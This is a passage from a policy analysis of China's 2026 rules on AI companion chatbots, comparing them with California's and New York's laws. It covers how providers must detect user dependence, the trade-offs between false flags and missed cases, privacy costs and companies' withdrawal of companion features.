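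| Pop-up saying that the content comes from AI | On signs of dependence, at first use and at each new login | On signs of dependence |
| Long sessions | After two hours, a prompt to pause | Every two hours, a prompt to watch the time |
| Explicit talk of suicide or self-harm | A person takes over the chat, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
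| Who must supply a contact | Minors and older people | Users in general |
| Simulated relatives | Banned for older people | Banned for minors, as are virtual partners |

The final text no longer tells providers to assess every user's emotions and dependence. According to the Chinese wording reported in Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a provider must show the pop-up when it "discovers" a tendency towards excessive dependence. A company could read that as permission not to look, since it won't discover dependence it doesn't look for.

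That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text. Article 10 requires providers to be able to warn of excessive dependence, and Article 13 requires them to identify safety risks to users promptly. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, also describes the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress. So providers probably still have some duty to detect dependence, but they can now wait for clear signs instead of scoring every user. That should produce fewer false flags and more missed cases.

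### How many mistakes each response can tolerate

The Measures match stronger responses to more serious signs.

| What the provider finds | Required response | Effect of a mistake | Tolerance for false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive dependence or addiction | A pop-up saying that the content comes from AI | Brief irritation | High |
| Extreme emotional swings | Calming content and encouragement to seek help | An interrupted or patronised user | Moderate |
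| Major financial loss, or clear signs of a threat to life such as suicide or self-harm | Practical help and contact with a guardian or emergency contact | Someone close to the user learns something private, or false | Very low |

Caixin Global (2025) reported 70.3 million active users of AI social apps in China in November 2025. If 0.15% of them were excessively dependent, and providers screened every user once with a test that had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, about 95,000 dependent users and 3.5 million others would see the pop-up. The 0.15% figure is OpenAI's estimate for a general assistant. The true rate among users of companion apps is probably higher, but most of the pop-ups could still go to people who are not dependent.

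That may not matter much, because a mistaken pop-up takes only a few seconds of someone's time. But the benefit is also small, because the pop-up tells users that they are talking to an AI, which nearly all of them know and which the provider must tell them anyway. Liu Xiaochun, a legal scholar whom Xinhua quotes, thinks such reminders are appropriate when users begin to confuse virtual relationships with real ones. But a person can depend heavily on a chatbot without mistaking it for a human. Liu also wants systems to encourage these users to spend more time with friends and family, which seems more likely to help, but the Measures don't require it for dependence.

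For extreme emotional swings, missing a case is usually worse than raising a false flag, so a provider can justify a low threshold. A user acting out a tragic love story may find a sudden suggestion to seek help annoying. The calming content could also harm people who really are distressed if it is a stock reply that ignores what they have just said.

Contacting someone other than the user requires far greater accuracy. Even with a specificity of 99.9%, one round of screening 70.3 million users would wrongly alert the families or friends of about 70,000 users. At 99.99%, the figure would be about 7,000. The requirement that signs of danger be clear should help, because it directs providers to rely on what users say rather than on predictions based on mood.

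Financial loss is a much looser trigger. Many people suffer a serious loss without being in any danger, and they may confide in a chatbot because they haven't told their family. If a man whose emergency contact is his wife tells his AI companion that he has lost the couple's savings on shares, Article 13, read literally, obliges the provider to contact her. The rule makes more sense for fraud in progress, when a quick call could save the money.

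The final text also dropped the draft's human takeover, a possible safeguard. Singer and Sheehan describe the takeover as logistically complicated, and cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger's sudden appearance in a private conversation could make a crisis worse. Both are good reasons to remove it, but the person taking over might have noticed that the user was writing fiction and stopped a mistaken call. The Measures don't require anyone to review a conversation before the provider contacts a relative. OpenAI's reviewers do this for self-harm alerts without joining the chat, which avoids Daum's objection, although a stranger still reads the conversation.

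### What counts as excessive dependence

The Measures don't define excessive dependence or list any signs of it. A provider could count hours, look for statements that the chatbot is irreplaceable, or track how often a user comes back after saying goodbye. Each method would pick out different people, and the Measures don't specify which of them the provider must identify.

Users' own statements wouldn't be enough to identify dependence. Xinhua reports a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they would rather talk only to AI than to other people. This sounds like the exclusive attachment that worries regulators, but some of the children may have been describing a bad day, and an answer this common can't by itself identify the few in serious trouble.

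Such a statement also seems far more common in a survey than in chats. Nguyen and colleagues found only five messages among 12,726 in which American adults told a companion that it reduced their wish for human company. The two groups differ in age and country, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a provider reading messages could miss many people who would admit to the feeling if asked. A short question inside the app might work better than a classifier, though users might stop answering honestly once they learned that doing so leads to pop-ups.

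Chinese regulators often leave such details to technical standards. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report by a European standards project in China, describes work on a mandatory standard for these services. The drafters planned a basic and an enhanced level of requirements and were still debating over-reliance and how finely to classify risks. They expected approval in April 2027, about nine months after the Measures took effect, and until then companies have to act on dependence without a standard that defines it.

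USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes safety advice that the same standards committee issued on 24 August. The advice is for individual users and covers topics such as choosing legitimate services and recognising AI's mistakes. It does not cover how a provider should detect dependence.

The Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the Measures need clearer definitions and rely on too simple a criterion for deciding who is vulnerable. They propose considering users' mental state and assessing risk in advance. A person's mental state is probably a better guide to vulnerability than age alone. But an assessment before use would be a screening test with its own false positives, and people who wanted a companion would soon learn which answers to give.

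### Companies removed the companions

The largest Chinese AI companies responded by withdrawing features. According to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026), Tencent removed custom characters from its Yuanbao assistant in June. Alibaba's Qwen disabled human-like and user-created agents on 10 July, and ByteDance's Doubao announced its agents would go offline on 15 July. These features let people build tutors and assistants as well as friends and partners. The companies did not change their general-purpose assistants, according to Just Security.

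The companies may have withdrawn custom characters for reasons other than the difficulty of detecting dependence. Doubao cited adjustments to its product, and the companies may have been more worried about the Measures' ban on virtual partners for minors or the safety assessments they require. But withdrawal did mean that the companies no longer had to detect dependence among people who used custom characters. It had the same effect on those users as flagging all of them, which would give a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

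Some of those people grieved for their companions. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a woman who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend, and Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that users felt an "emotional void". As with the closure of Soulmate, their grief is better evidence of attachment than of harm. The reports also do not show what happened to users who felt relieved or hardly noticed.

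Researchers could have used the shutdowns to answer part of that question. A great many people lost a companion within a few weeks, on dates announced beforehand. Surveys just before the loss and some months later could have shown whether users' sleep, friendships and mood improved or got worse, and whether heavy users fared differently from light ones. The chat histories would have been useful too, but Qwen's users lost access to theirs, and Doubao said its agents' data would be unrecoverable in the app after 15 October.

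News coverage since July has been much more about withdrawn features and unhappy users than about inspections or fines, so it offers little evidence of how regulators interpret excessive dependence.

### Reminders on a clock

California and New York avoid having to define dependence by requiring reminders at fixed intervals. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to repeat this every three hours in a long conversation. Under California's SB 243, in force since early 2026, a company that knows a user is a minor must remind them every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Singer and Sheehan note that it is somewhat unclear whether either law covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companions.

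Both laws still require some detection. Companies must have a protocol for suicidal expression that includes referring users to crisis services, and they can't follow it without recognising such messages. California's break reminder also depends on knowing who is a minor. But unlike in China, a company in either state can comply without judging whether anyone's attachment has gone too far.

If a company sends a reminder to every user, it can't misclassify anybody. If 150 of 100,000 users are dependent, reminders targeted with the test used above would reach 135 of them and about 5,000 other users. A universal reminder would reach all 150, along with the other 99,850 users. If the message is harmless, sending it to everyone is better for the people who need it, and the company doesn't have to analyse private conversations.

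Targeting users who show signs of dependence makes sense when the response would burden other users or can be tailored to the person. People also learn to ignore messages that appear all the time. A reminder that appeared only after a user had cancelled plans three times to stay with the chatbot might get more attention, especially if it mentioned the plans. China's dependence pop-up doesn't have this advantage if it only repeats that the content comes from AI.

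Timed reminders aren't quite universal either, because they reach only people with long sessions. In Milton and colleagues' survey, those weren't the more dependent people. A person who opens an app 15 times a day for 20 minutes each time would spend five hours on it without seeing China's two-hour reminder or California's three-hour one. Someone who used it for a single afternoon without a break would see China's. The Measures also don't specify how long a pause must be before the two-hour count restarts.

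### Whether the law should require detection

One argument for a duty to detect dependence is that the company has the messages, while parents and friends often don't know that a chatbot is involved. The company also earns money from people who keep coming back, so it has little reason to look for those who can't stop. Gambling operators have the same conflict of interest, and regulators made them assess their customers' risk. Without some obligation, a chatbot company might study dependence only as far as that helps it sell more subscriptions.

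But that duty came after years of research linking betting records to answers on a questionnaire about harm, and even the resulting models are often wrong. No comparable evidence exists for chatbots. A company told to detect something undefined can satisfy the rule with almost any classifier, or can remove the feature that attracts attention. Geopolitechs thought even the draft's more specific requirements would be extremely hard to put into practice.

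Privacy is the other serious objection. A false flag burdens only the person flagged, but software that looks for dependence has to analyse everyone's conversations. Let S be the cost to each user of having a company study their emotions, B the benefit of a correct response and C the cost of a mistaken one. Detection is then worthwhile only if

p × sens × B > S + (1 − p) × (1 − spec) × C

With a base rate of 0.15% and a sensitivity of 90%, the left side is 0.00135 × B. Even if mistaken flags did no harm, the benefit of helping one dependent user would have to be more than about 740 times the privacy harm to one user. A phone call that saves a life would easily meet that standard, but a pop-up about AI-generated content almost certainly wouldn't, unless users hardly minded the analysis.

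Dependence develops over months, so detecting it means keeping a history of someone's moods and relationships, or at least a running score. This would be a new and very sensitive record, which an employee could misuse or a hacker could steal. Supporters can fairly reply that checking single messages adds little risk to privacy, because companies already process every message and scan many of them for suicidal intent, but this reply doesn't cover a record kept over months.

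The Measures give users' data some protection. Providers must encrypt interaction data, let users copy or delete it, and obtain separate consent before training models on sensitive personal information. They also need consent to pass the data to third parties, except where the law provides otherwise, and that exception could allow a record of someone's emotional state to reach the authorities. It is unclear whether deleting a chat would also delete a dependence score the provider had calculated from it.

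Under the consent rule, a company that wanted to train a better classifier on intimate conversations would probably need permission from the people who wrote them, and those who agreed might differ from those who most needed help. The draft was stricter and required separate consent for training on any interaction data.

China's penalties give companies only a modest reason to invest in accuracy. According to Latham & Watkins, fines for serious violations or a refusal to make corrections range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and can reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health is harmed. An order to suspend the service would be a much greater threat. Because the highest fines depend on harm to life or health, they give providers more reason to avoid missing emergencies than to avoid needless calls to families or improve the detection of dependence.

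California relies more on lawsuits. SB 243 lets injured users sue for damages, which leaves companies free to choose their own methods but liable if they fail. Courts would see cases that ended badly, with evidence about what the company knew, but would rarely see users embarrassed by a mistaken flag. Singer and Sheehan point out that neither country's approach has been tested at scale.

Both approaches could produce data. SB 243, as signed, requires companies to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the figures. A count of referrals doesn't show how many were warranted or how many people the company missed. But if one company's rate per user were ten times another's, regulators would have reason to ask whether its users were in more distress or its threshold for referral was lower.

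In China, a provider must submit a safety assessment to the provincial authorities when it launches such a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers the number of users, their ages, how long they spend on the service, and how the provider identifies and handles extreme situations. It doesn't have to include the number of users flagged as dependent or the share of flags that were wrong, and the Measures don't require anyone to publish it. The drafters of the 2027 standard could add both figures and a check of a random sample of unflagged users before deciding how much more detection to require.
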